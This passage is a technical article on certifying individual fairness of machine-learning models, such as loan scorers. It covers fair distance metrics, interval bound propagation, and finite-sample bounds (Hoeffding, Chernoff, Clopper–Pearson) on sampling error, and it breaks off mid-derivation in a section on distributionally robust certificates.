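# Certifying Individual Fairness on a Sample of Observed Individuals, and the Error This Introduces

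## Individual fairness, certificates and the empirical distribution

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs to people who are similar for the task at hand. The more common alternative in machine learning is group fairness, which requires statistics such as the approval rate to be similar across groups such as men and women. A model can satisfy group fairness and still treat a particular person badly. For example, a bank could approve equal shares of men and women but choose the men on merit and the women at random. Individual fairness rules this out because it compares pairs of people.

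Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the requirement its formal definition. They describe a classifier as a rule M that assigns to each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. A distance d(x, y) expresses how different two people are for the task, from near 0 for very similar people to near 1 for very dissimilar ones. The classifier is individually fair if every pair of people satisfies

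D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. A loan has only two outcomes, approval and refusal, and with a common choice of D the left side is simply the difference between two approval probabilities. Suppose two applicants have nearly the same income, debts and repayment record, so that d = 0.05. If the bank approves one of them with probability 0.70, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.65 and 0.75. For two applicants at distance 0.9 the rule demands almost nothing.

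A bank could always comply by giving everyone the same probability, so the difficulty is being fair and useful at once. Dwork and colleagues proposed minimizing the lender's expected loss, subject to one fairness constraint for each pair of people. A linear program can do this, but it requires a list of the people. Dwork and colleagues assumed that they had the full set of real individuals, and noted that anyone with only a subsample must also extend the classifier to everyone else. Rothblum and Yona (2018) addressed this problem in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, and pointed out that perfect fairness on a training set generally does not carry over to the population it came from.

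Work on certificates mostly uses a version of the definition with two thresholds. In the form that Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, adopt, a model f is locally fair at a person x if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε for every y with d(x, y) ≤ δ.

The threshold δ determines who counts as similar to x, and ε is the largest change in output that is tolerated. The violation at x, written v(x), is the smallest ε for which the condition holds. If an applicant scores 0.60 and the scores of everyone within δ range from 0.55 to 0.68, the violation is 0.08. The threshold version is looser than Dwork and colleagues' original in one respect, because it allows the outputs for two people at distance zero to differ by up to ε, while the original requires them to be equal.

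A local certificate is a proved upper limit on v(x) for one person. It can be useful by itself. For example, *FairProof* (2024) describes a scheme in which each customer receives a certificate for their own query.

### The fair distance

Everything above depends on the distance d, which mathematics does not supply. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. This has mostly not happened. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* that they knew of no widely accepted fair distance for most tasks, and they blamed this for the common view that individual fairness is impractical.

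A simple way to measure the distance between two people is to compare them feature by feature, giving protected attributes a weight of zero. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) considers this distance among several others. Under it, two applicants who differ only in gender are at distance zero. Its weakness is that other features, such as occupation and marital status, also carry information about gender, and a model can use them as stand-ins.

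A distance learned from data can discount the stand-ins as well. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, did this on the Adult data set, which holds census features for about 45,000 people and whose usual task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They first fitted a logistic regression that predicts gender from the other features. Its weights form a vector, and this vector points in the direction along which the data reveal gender. They then collected three sensitive directions: the learned one, the gender feature itself and the race feature. To compare two people, one splits the difference between them into a part that lies along the sensitive directions and a remainder, and counts only the remainder. In symbols,

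d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ (I − P) (x − y)),

where P is the projection onto the sensitive directions. With two features and a single sensitive direction (0.6, 0.8), applicants who differ by (0.3, 0.4) are at distance zero, because their difference lies wholly along that direction. Applicants who differ by (0.4, −0.3) are at distance 0.5, although the plain distance is 0.5 in both cases.

There is some evidence that the learned distance also accounts for sensitive differences its designers did not specify. Yurochkin and colleagues made two copies of each test record, one labeled husband and one labeled wife, and counted how often a classifier gave both the same answer. An ordinary network gave the same answer for 84.8% of pairs, and a network trained with the learned distance for 93.4%, even though the husband and wife features were not among the chosen sensitive directions. Balanced accuracy fell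 from 82.9% to 78.9%.

Mukherjee and colleagues learn the distance either from groups of examples that people regard as comparable or from yes-or-no human judgments on pairs. Their analysis of the first method splits the error of the learned distance into a part that shrinks as the data grow and a part that remains if the supposedly comparable examples also differ in ways that matter for the task. A certificate takes the distance as given, so a model can have an excellent certificate even if the distance is wrong about which people are similar.

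### Computing a local certificate

The violation at x is a maximum over everyone within δ of x, including people who appear in no data set, so one cannot find it by checking cases. Wicker and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on it. They enclose everyone within δ of x in a box, which has a separate range for each feature, and then work out which outputs the network can produce on that box.

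They prove that if the distance has the form √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)) for some matrix S, then everyone within δ of x lies inside a box that extends δ√Sᵢᵢ to either side of x in feature i.

The theorem needs an invertible matrix S, which is a problem for the learned distance. Movement along a sensitive direction adds no distance, so people arbitrarily far apart along it still count as similar, and no finite box encloses them all. A certifier can handle this by limiting every feature to its possible range, much as Benussi and colleagues do when they work on a bounded set of inputs. Wicker and colleagues instead use I − P as S in their appendix. That matrix has no inverse, so the theorem does not cover it, and the formula would make the box narrowest in the features that should vary most freely.

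The second step is interval bound propagation, a technique that Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, developed for image classifiers under attack. It pushes the box through the network one layer at a time:

1. Write the box as a center m and a half-width r for each coordinate.
2. For a layer that computes Wz + b, the new center is Wm + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed.
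3. Convert back to lower and upper ends, and apply the activation function to each end. This is valid because the usual activation functions never decrease.

The cost is about that of running the network twice.

A model with two inputs and one neuron shows the whole procedure. Let the score of a loan application be

f = max(0, 0.6·income − 0.2·g + 0.3),

where income runs from 0 to 1 and g is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. The fair distance is the difference in income alone, and δ = 0.1. The applicant has income 0.5 and g = 0, which gives a score of 0.60.

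Everyone within δ has an income between 0.4 and 0.6 and either value of g, so the box runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in income and from 0 to 1 in g. Its center is (0.5, 0.5) and its half-widths are 0.1 and 0.5. The neuron maps the center to 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.50. The new half-width is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.16. The scores therefore lie between 0.34 and 0.66, and the max changes nothing because both ends are positive. The width of this range, 0.32, is the certified upper bound on the violation at this applicant.

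This model is small enough that we can also find the true violation. Among people within δ of the applicant, the one whose score differs most has income 0.4, g = 1 and a score of 0.34. This is 0.26 below the applicant's score, with 0.20 of the difference due to the protected attribute and 0.06 due to income. The certificate is therefore valid but somewhat higher than the true violation.

The bound on the difference in scores can never be too low, provided that the first box contains everyone within δ of the applicant. At each layer, the new box contains every value that the layer can produce from the old one, so the final range contains the scores of the applicant and every similar person. No two of these scores can differ by more than the width of the range.

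The certified value can be too high for several reasons. In the example, the certificate gives the full width of the score range, while the violation is the distance from the applicant's own score to the farther end. Comparing both ends with the known score of 0.60 gives the exact violation, 0.26. The box may also contain people who are not similar to the applicant. If the second input were savings and similarity were measured by straight-line distance, the people within 0.1 of the applicant would fill a circle, but the corners of the box around it would be 0.14 away. This gets much worse as the number of features grows, and Wicker and colleagues show that the share of the box occupied by similar people can shrink faster than exponentially.

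Depth adds another source of slack, because interval arithmetic ignores how values in the same layer depend on one another. Suppose two hidden neurons both pass on the income unchanged and the output subtracts one from the other, so the output is 0 for everybody. If income ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, interval arithmetic includes the impossible case where one neuron is at 0.6 and the other is at 0.4. The computed output range is therefore −0.2 to 0.2, which gives a certificate of 0.4 for a model with no violation. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be quite weak on an arbitrary network, and found that including the bound in the training objective makes it much tighter.

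A high certificate is therefore weak evidence of unfairness. Zhang and Sun (2025) observe in *Correct-By-Construction* that passing verification is, in general, sufficient but not necessary for fairness.

### Every input, the population or the sample

A bank does not deploy a model for one applicant, so local results have to add up to something about many people. There are three natural targets:

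- every possible input: the maximum of v(x) over all x;
- the population average: the expected value of v(x) when x comes from the population distribution P;
- the observed average: (1/n) Σ v(xᵢ) over n people x₁, …, xₙ on record.

Proving fairness for every possible input gives the strongest assurance, and Benussi and colleagues argue for it because checking a finite set of people leaves room for unfairness elsewhere. But such a proof also has to cover inputs that describe nobody, such as Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. They also report that training a network of only 32 hidden units to meet the fairness requirement on every possible input can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors.

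A lender or a regulator would want the population average because it covers the people the model will actually judge, weighted by how often it will encounter them. But individual fairness was originally a guarantee to each person, and an average guarantees less. If 1% of applicants have a violation of 0.9 and the rest have none, the average is 0.009, which looks harmless despite the large violations for that 1%.

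Nobody can compute the population average, because nobody knows P. What the certifier has is a sample. The usual step is to replace P with the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observed individuals probability 1/n. The probability that it assigns to any set A of possible people is

Pₙ(A) = (1/n) × (the number of observed individuals xᵢ that belong to A).

If the sample contains 1,000 people, Pₙ gives each of them a weight of 0.001 and everyone else a weight of zero. An expected value under Pₙ is an ordinary average over the sample, so the third target is the second with Pₙ in place of P. Wicker and colleagues call this a practical choice and use it to build a stricter requirement, distributional individual fairness, which limits the average violation for every distribution near the given one. Certifiers of group fairness face the same problem. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025)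 notes that the computable certificate is based on the empirical distribution, while the claim of interest is about the population.

Current tools also report results over observed people, though not always as an average. The verification program in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of inputs for which it can prove fairness. On the Adult data, with a network of two small hidden layers, that share was 87% when the other features could move by 0.01, and 22% when they could move by 0.10. Each proof covers a continuous region around a person, including people who were not observed, but the 87% is still a proportion of the sample.

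Extending a certificate from one distribution to another requires a separate argument. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that certificates on artificially generated data establish nothing about a different real population unless there are independent grounds for thinking the two distributions are close. If the total variation distance between them is at most t, the frequency of any yes-or-no property differs by at most t.

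That argument fails for the empirical distribution Pₙ. When people have a feature that varies continuously, such as exact income, the n observed points have probability zero under P and probability one under Pₙ. The total variation distance between P and Pₙ is then 1, the largest possible value, however big the sample. A valid argument must instead rely on the observed people being random draws from P. An argument of this kind fails if they are not, as when a bank has records only of applicants from one state but plans to lend in another.

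### Sampling error and looseness

Write u(x) for the local certificate at x, so that u(x) ≥ v(x) always. The certifier reports the average of u over the sample, and the quantity of interest is the average of v over the population. The difference between them splits into two parts:

reported figure − true population violation
= (sample average of u − population average of u) + (population average of u − population average of v).

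The first bracket is the sampling error, which can be positive or negative. The second is the looseness of the certificate, which is never negative because u is never below v. A certificate is falsely reassuring when its reported figure is below the true violation, and only sampling error can cause that here.

Suppose that 2% of applicants have a violation of 0.80 and the other 98% have one of 0.05, so the population average is 0.065. Suppose also that every local certificate is 0.01 too high. A sample of 50 applicants misses the 2% entirely with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The reported figure is then 0.06, which is below the population average. All 50 local certificates are valid, and their average is a valid upper bound for those 50 people but not for the population.

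A loose upper bound errs in the opposite direction, so a fair model may get a certificate too high to be useful. Wicker and colleagues found that their upper bounds rose steadily as networks grew, which they attribute to the approximation and not necessarily to less fair models.

More computation or a better method reduces looseness, but more data does not. One can estimate the looseness by searching near each person for someone similar who gets a very different output. The violation is at least as large as the difference in their outputs, so the looseness is at most the gap between that difference and the certificate. The search has to stay within δ, however. Wicker and colleagues search the whole box, so their lower figure could come from a corner outside δ.

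Sampling error cannot be calculated from the sample alone. In the example, the 50 applicants give no sign that 2% are missing. A larger sample makes such an omission less likely, with a probability of about 1 in 24,000 for 500 applicants. For a given sample size, Hoeffding's inequality provides a limit on the error that holds with a chosen probability.

The two errors can also cancel. If the local certificates had been too high by 0.02, the reported figure would have been 0.07 and the claim about the population would have been true by accident. A certifier cannot rely on this. An exact certificate would remove the overestimate that offset the sampling error, so on the same unlucky sample it would report 0.05 and mislead more than the loose one.

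## Theory: sampling error when the model and the score are fixed

The simplest case is an average of local certificates over n people who were not used in training. A certifier draws them independently from the population distribution P, computes u(x) for each, and reports the average, û. The model and the certification method are already fixed, so only the choice of people is random. If μ is the population average of u, the sampling error is û − μ. An upper bound on μ is also an upper bound on the population's average violation, because u(x) is never below the violation v(x).

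### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the probability that a sum of independent random quantities strays from its expected value by a given amount. In the simplest version, one needs to know only the range of the quantities. A violation lies between 0 and 1, and so does a local certificate on an approval probability. For such scores the inequality is

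Pr(|û − μ| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²).

With 1,000 people and τ = 0.05, the right side is 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.013. At least 98.6% of samples of that size therefore have an average within 0.05 of the population's, however the certificates are distributed.

The proof uses the exponential moment method, also known as Chernoff's method, which Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, writes out in full. Consider the dangerous direction, in which the sample average falls short of μ by τ or more:

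1. The total shortfall, Σ(μ − u(xᵢ)), is then at least nτ. Multiply both sides by some t > 0 and take exponentials. The event is still the same, but it now concerns a positive quantity.
2. Apply Markov's inequality: a positive quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c. The probability of the shortfall is therefore at most e^(−tnτ) times the expected value of e^(t × total shortfall).
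3. Because the people are independent, this expected value is a product with one factor per person.
4. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8). A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and e^(t²/8) is the value that a bell curve with variance 1/4 would give.
5. The bound is now exp(−tnτ + nt²/8). It is smallest at t = 4τ, where it equals exp(−2nτ²).

The same argument bounds the probability that the average is too high, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2. Using the exponential in the first step makes the result much tighter than squaring the error, as in Chebyshev's inequality. For 1,000 people and τ = 0.05, the bound is 0.013 rather than 0.10.

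The names of these results overlap. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) credits the first bounds of this type to Bernstein in 1924 and calls the whole family "Chernoff inequalities". Wicker and colleagues attribute their own finite-sample bound to Chernoff in one place and to Hoeffding in another. It is clearer to call the formula above Hoeffding's bound and a sharper formula that uses relative entropy Chernoff's bound.

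### Sample size, error and cost

Setting the right side of Hoeffding's inequality to at most β and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2τ²), or equivalently τ = √(ln(2/β) / (2n)).

*Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives the same sample size as the classical rule for estimating an unknown rate. Lemma 1 of Wicker and colleagues uses the same formula for a harder quantity, the worst average over nearby distributions.

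| People (n) | τ at β = 0.05 | τ at β = 0.01 | τ at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.195 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0051 | 0.0062 |

Halving the error τ requires four times as many people. Reducing the failure probability β has a much smaller effect on the sample size, because β appears only inside a logarithm. An error of 0.01 requires 18,445 people at β = 0.05 and 38,005 at β = 0.001, so cutting β by a factor of 50 only about doubles the sample.

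A certifier who only needs an upper limit on the population average can use one direction of the inequality. The error term is then √(ln(1/β) / (2n)), and 14,979 people are enough for an error of 0.01 at β = 0.05. In the earlier example, the certificates of 50 applicants averaged 0.06 because the sample missed the 2% of people with large violations. The one-sided error term for 50 people is 0.173, so the certifier would report an upper limit of 0.233. This limit is correct but not very informative, because it is well above the true average violation of 0.065.

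The computing time needed to certify each person also affects the choice of n. Interval bound propagation is so fast that a certifier is likely to run out of records before computing time. Exact solvers can take much longer because, according to Wicker and colleagues, the computation in each solver step grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, and the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

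Suppose a lender has 10,000 suitable records and one hour of computing time. A fast method certifies all of them, with a two-sided error of 0.014 at β = 0.05. An exact solver that takes 10 seconds per person certifies 360, with an error of 0.072. The exact solver gives the lower overall limit only if it reduces the average certificate by more than 0.058. A reduction that large is unlikely on a small network with tight interval bounds but possible on a large network with loose ones.

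### A tighter bound near zero

Step 4 of the proof assumes the worst possible variance, 1/4, which occurs when half the people score 0 and half score 1. The certificates of a fairly trained model are distributed very differently. A score between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). For μ = 0.01, this bound is 0.0099, roughly a twenty-fifth of 1/4.

Chernoff's bound keeps μ in the calculation. For a yes/no score one can compute the exponential moment exactly and then choose the best t. For any value r below μ, the result is

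Pr(û ≤ r) ≤ exp(−n · kl(r, μ)),

where kl(r, μ) = r ln(r/μ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − μ)).

The function kl is the relative entropy between two yes/no distributions with rates r and μ. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

Local certificates are not yes/no scores, but the bound still applies to them. Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022), in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables*, prove a one-sided version for any independent scores between 0 and 1 that share a distribution. The reason is that the exponential function is convex, so among all such scores with a given mean, the yes/no score has the largest exponential moment. To find the upper limit, a certifier looks for the largest μ that satisfies

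kl(û, μ) ≤ ln(1/β) / n.

There is no closed formula for this μ, but a computer can find it almost instantly by bisection.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) points out that the Chernoff limit is never above the Hoeffding limit, because the relative entropy is never less than 2(r − μ)². The two limits are nearly equal when μ is near 1/2. For small μ, the relative entropy is at least (r − μ)²/(2μ). At μ = 0.01 this lower bound is 50(r − μ)², which is 25 times Hoeffding's exponent.

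Wicker and colleagues provide a case where this matters. For one network that predicts income from US census records, they report an average local certificate of 0.002 over 1,000 test individuals. Hoeffding's one-sided error term for 1,000 people at β = 0.05 is 0.0387, so the upper limit for the population is about 0.041, twenty times the observed average. For Chernoff's bound, the right side of the condition is ln(20)/1,000, or about 0.0030. At μ = 0.0077 the relative entropy is

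0.002 ln(0.002/0.0077) + 0.998 ln(0.998/0.9923) ≈ −0.0027 + 0.0057 = 0.0030,

so the limit is about 0.0077. Both limits are valid for the same data, but the second is less than a fifth of the first.

The difference in required sample size is even larger. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that the population average is below 0.01, and the sample average is 0.002. Hoeffding's inequality requires 23,405 people and Chernoff's bound requires 623.

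*Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes the same problem in tests of how often a question-answering system gives ridiculous answers, a rate that should be very close to zero. Hoeffding's bound on the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, whatever the true rate. When the true rate is near 0 or 1, Chernoff's bound on the error shrinks faster, almost in proportion to the sample size.

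### Exact limits for yes/no scores, and limits that use the variance

Certifiers often report a share instead of an average, such as the share of people whose local certificate exceeds 0.1. Each person scores 0 or 1, and the number of ones, k, follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) uses this distribution directly. Its one-sided upper limit is the rate p at which a sample of n people would contain k or fewer ones with probability exactly β. For k = 2 and n = 1,000, the 95% limit is 0.0063, compared with 0.0077 from Chernoff's bound and 0.041 from Hoeffding's inequality.

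The exact limit is never looser than Hoeffding's, a fact that *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses in a proof. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* recommends the exact limit whenever scores are 0 or 1. The exact limit still has some slack because k can only be a whole number, so the claim in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) that it holds with probability exactly 1 − β is too strong. For example, if the true rate is 0.002 and n = 1,000, the limit is about 0.003 even when k = 0, so it is always above the true rate.

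Some tools have used weaker methods than necessary. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) examines statistical model checking, which estimates from simulated runs how often a system satisfies a property. It proves that one method from the verification literature is equivalent to Clopper–Pearson with a failure probability of β/n instead of β. With no violations among 1,000 people, using β/n would raise the one-sided 95% limit from 0.0030 to 0.0099.

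Neither the exact limit nor Chernoff's bound helps much when everyone has a similar, moderate certificate. If the certificates average 0.30 and rarely stray far from it, the average should be easy to estimate, but Chernoff's bound has to allow for a population in which 30% of people score 1 and the rest score 0. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, address this by measuring the spread. With probability at least 1 − β,

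μ ≤ û + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the certificates. If the true variance were known, an older result, Bennett's inequality, would give a similar limit. Maurer and Pontil show that the sample variance is unlikely to be much too low, and divide the failure probability equally between the two statements. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that this equal split makes the interval about 11% longer than necessary at the 95% level in large samples, and derives a sharper version.

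The limits compare as follows for three samples of 1,000 people, all one-sided at 95%:

| Observed certificates | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Clopper–Pearson | Maurer and Pontil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.039 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0086 |
| Two people at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.041 | 0.0077 | 0.0063 | 0.014 |
| Average 0.30, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.339 | 0.336 | does not apply | 0.313 |

Chernoff's bound is therefore better for a model whose certificates are almost all near zero, at least at this sample size, while the variance-based limit is better when certificates are moderate and similar. A certifier should choose between them before seeing the sample. The certifier can also compute both and report the lower one, provided each uses a failure probability of β/2.

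The usual textbook interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would be shorter than any of these, but it relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for rare events. If all 1,000 certificates are 0, the standard error is also 0 and the interval contains only 0, even though some people in the population may have violations.

Hoeffding's inequality, in its general form, can be improved only slightly. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that the 1963 results were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of the theorems. For a certifier, the choice among the existing bounds matters far more than these refinements.

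### What an average hides

An accurate average can reveal little about the worst-treated people. Suppose none of the n sampled people has a certificate above 0.1. If a share p of the population does, the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n. Finding no such people in a sample of 1,000 therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For a lender with two million applicants, that is about 6,000 people. No better bound can remove this limitation, because a population with that rate would produce a sample with none of them about 5% of the time.

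A limit on the average also limits the share of people with large violations. If the population average is at most 0.0077, then at most about 1.5% of people can have a violation of 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.0077. Counting the people in the sample with large certificates can give a lower limit. If none of the 1,000 people has a certificate of 0.5 or more, the limit on that share is 0.3%.

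Sampling error is larger for small groups, because a group with population share q contributes only about nq people to its own estimate. If q is 2%, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 members of the group, and Hoeffding's two-sided error for 20 people is 0.30. Even if none of the 20 has a violation, the exact limit on the group's violation rate is 14%. A limit of 0.0077 on the population average still allows an average violation of up to 0.38 within this group if everyone else has none. This matters for individual fairness because the people most likely to receive unequal treatment may well belong to such a group.

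The remedy is to sample the group directly. Keeping the error for one group within 0.05 requires a sample of 738 members. When q is 2%, a certifier needs a general sample of about 36,900 people to get that many, but only 738 people if it can draw at random from a list of the group's members. To keep the error within 0.05 for ten groups at once, the certifier must divide β by ten, which raises the requirement to 1,199 people per group.

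This approach works only for groups that somebody has thought to name. Another option is to bound the average over the worst-treated fraction a of the population, whoever they are. This average is called conditional value at risk. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* gives a bound whose error term is Hoeffding's one-sided error divided by a. For the worst 5%, the error term is 0.77 with a sample of 1,000 people, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 59,915 people.

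### The assumptions

All of these limits hold for any population distribution, but they do depend on how the certifier obtained the sample and computed the scores.

The people must be independent draws from P. If they come from a different population, the bound holds for that population instead. Dependence between people is a less obvious problem. Suppose 1,000 records come from 250 households of four whose members have nearly the same features. The households are independent but the people are not, so the certifier should use n = 250, and the two-sided error at β = 0.05 is 0.086 instead of 0.043. Dependence from sampling at random without replacement is harmless, because Hoeffding extended the inequality to such samples from a finite list. An auditor would normally select customers this way. The guarantee is void if the party being certified picks the sample.

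Hoeffding's bound requires the scores to have a known range. If they run from 0 to M rather than 0 to 1, the error term is M times larger. This affects certificates on a network's raw outputs, which have no natural maximum, unlike its probabilities. Without a maximum, a few people can dominate the population average and be absent from the sample. For example, if one person in 10,000 has a score of 10,000, these people add 1 to the population average, but a sample of 1,000 includes none of them about 90% of the time.

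The model, the fair distance, the threshold δ and the certification method must all be fixed before the certifier draws the sample. Foong and colleagues state that the model must not depend on the test sample, so a trained model needs held-out data. If the model was trained on the people in the sample, it may have learned to treat them more fairly than other people, and the independence argument in the proof fails.

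Choosing among finished models causes a milder version of the same problem. If a bank computes certificates for 100 models on one sample and deploys the best, it may have picked the model whose fairness that sample overstates most. Maurer and Pontil give the standard correction, which replaces ln(1/β) with ln(100/β). For 1,000 people at β = 0.05, this raises the one-sided error from 0.039 to 0.062. The correction has to count every model the bank compared, including the ones it discarded.

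The sample size must also be fixed in advance. If a certifier keeps adding people and stops as soon as the limit falls below a target, every check is another chance for the limit to fall below it by luck. A certifier who plans ten checks can divide β by ten, which makes all of them valid together but raises the one-sided error at n = 1,000 from 0.039 to 0.051. Sampling that continues until a decision is reached calls for sequential methods, because a bound for fixed n does not cover it.

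### Finite-sample intervals in a group-based certificate

The same inequalities also work in a certificate that is not a simple average. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, certify a group-based property. They put an upper limit on a model's expected loss, such as its error rate, over every distribution that lies within a set Hellinger distance of the training distribution and in which each label is equally common in every protected group. The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

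Their method divides people into cells by protected attribute and true label. With two groups and two labels there are four cells, one of which might be women with incomes above $50,000. In the simpler version, only the sizes of the cells can change between distributions. The certificate is the solution to a convex optimization problem whose inputs are each cell's population share and average loss. In the more general version, the people within a cell can change as well, and the method also needs the variance of the loss in each cell.

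None of these inputs is known exactly, so Kang and colleagues replace each one with an interval:

- For a cell's average loss, they use Hoeffding's inequality with the number of sampled people in that cell, not in the whole sample.
- For its population share, they use Hoeffding's inequality with the full sample.
- For its standard deviation, they use a result from Maurer and Pontil.

The optimization then searches for the worst outcome consistent with all the intervals, and Kang and colleagues prove that this problem is still convex. The resulting certificate is valid whenever every interval contains its true value. If each interval misses its true value with probability at most β, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − 2SCβ in the simpler version and 1 − 3SCβ in the general one, where S is the number of groups and C is the number of labels.

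These factors are significant even for four cells, because the simpler certificate needs 8 intervals and the general one needs 12. Kang and colleagues report using 90% confidence intervals in their experiments. If the 90% applies to each interval separately, the formulas guarantee a joint confidence of only 20% for the simpler certificate and give no guarantee for the general one. A joint confidence of 90% for the simpler certificate would require β = 0.0125 per interval, which makes each interval about 30% wider.

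Small cells cause most of the difficulty. In a sample of 1,000 with β = 0.0125, a cell with 50 people has an error of 0.23 on its average loss, and its population share could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The optimization finds the worst case, so it tends to give weight to the cells with the highest upper limits, and a cell's limit can be high only because few of its members are in the sample.

Kang and colleagues compute the intervals from the available sample, which they describe as the training dataset. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a model's loss on the people it was trained on, because that loss is usually lower than its loss on new people. The same formulas would be valid with a held-out sample, but each cell would have fewer people.

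## Theory: sampling error in a worst case over nearby distributions

An average of local certificates describes the population the sample came from. A lender may later use the same model on a somewhat different population, for example after a recession or in a new state. Distributional individual fairness allows for this by limiting the average violation on every distribution near the original one. The certificate is then the solution to an optimization problem instead of an average, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly.

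### The requirement

To turn one distribution into another, one has to move probability from some points to others. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of doing this:

W(P, Q) = (min E[c(X, Y)^p])^(1/p).

Here c is the distance moved, p is a chosen exponent of at least 1, X follows P, Y follows Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing X with Y. If the pairing that achieves the minimum moves 10% of the probability a distance of 0.5 and leaves the rest in place, the Wasserstein distance is 0.05 for p = 1 and about 0.16 for p = 2.

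Wicker and colleagues call a model distributionally individually fair if the average violation is at most ε under every distribution Q whose Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) from the population distribution P is at most γ. Let R(P) be the largest average violation over these distributions. When γ = 0, R(P) is the average violation in the population. If the possible inputs are bounded, a large enough γ makes R(P) equal to the largest violation on any input, because Q can then place everyone at the worst input.

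The idea comes from Yurochkin and colleagues, who limited the model's expected loss instead of its average violation. They set the cost of a move to the squared fair distance and did not let a move change a person's true label.

Other measures of closeness work badly with a sample. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that a ball based on relative entropy contains only distributions on points that already have positive probability. Such a ball around an empirical distribution would contain only reweightings of the observed people. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include unobserved people.

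The budget γ limits an average, so a worst case can use all of it to move a few people. In the group-fairness version in *From Fragile to Certified*, people keep their protected attribute and label, and the sizes of the groups' shifts, weighted by population share, must fit within the budget. With p = 1, a group with 2% of the population could use the whole budget by moving an average distance of 50γ.

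### Shifting the observed people

With the empirical distribution Pₙ in place of P, Wicker and colleagues look for the most damaging way to shift each observed person xᵢ by a vector φᵢ:

maximize (1/n) Σ v(xᵢ + φᵢ) subject to (1/n) Σ ‖φᵢ‖^p ≤ γ^p.

All n people share one budget. Suppose five people have no violation. Four of them would have a violation of 1 after shifts of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and no shift produces a violation for the fifth. With p = 1 and γ = 0.05, the shifts can total at most 0.25. Shifting the first two uses 0.15, and the remaining 0.10 is not enough for the third. The worst average violation is therefore 2/5, or 0.40.

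For a real network the distances to the nearest violations are unknown, and Wicker and colleagues note that finding the best shift is NP-hard even for one person. They therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the answer.

The lower bound comes from a gradient search that starts from random shifts within the budget. For each shifted person, the search looks for someone similar with a very different output, then adjusts the shifts to increase the difference. If a step exceeds the budget, the search can project the shifts back into it. Any shifts within the budget give a valid lower bound, provided that the comparison people are within δ. A poor search only makes the bound lower than it could be.

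### The upper bound

The certificate itself needs an upper bound. Let u(x, r) be the width of the certified score range for everyone within fair distance r of x, so the ordinary local certificate is u(x, δ). Wicker and colleagues replace each shift with a larger radius around the original person:

maximize (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ, δ + rᵢ) subject to (1/n) Σ rᵢ^p ≤ γ^p.

The problem now has one unknown number per person instead of a whole vector. Their proof cites the theorem itself for the inequality that makes this work, but the inequality is easy to derive:

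1. Suppose that a shift moves a person from x to x′, at distance r.
2. Anyone similar to x′ is within δ of x′, and therefore within δ + r of x.
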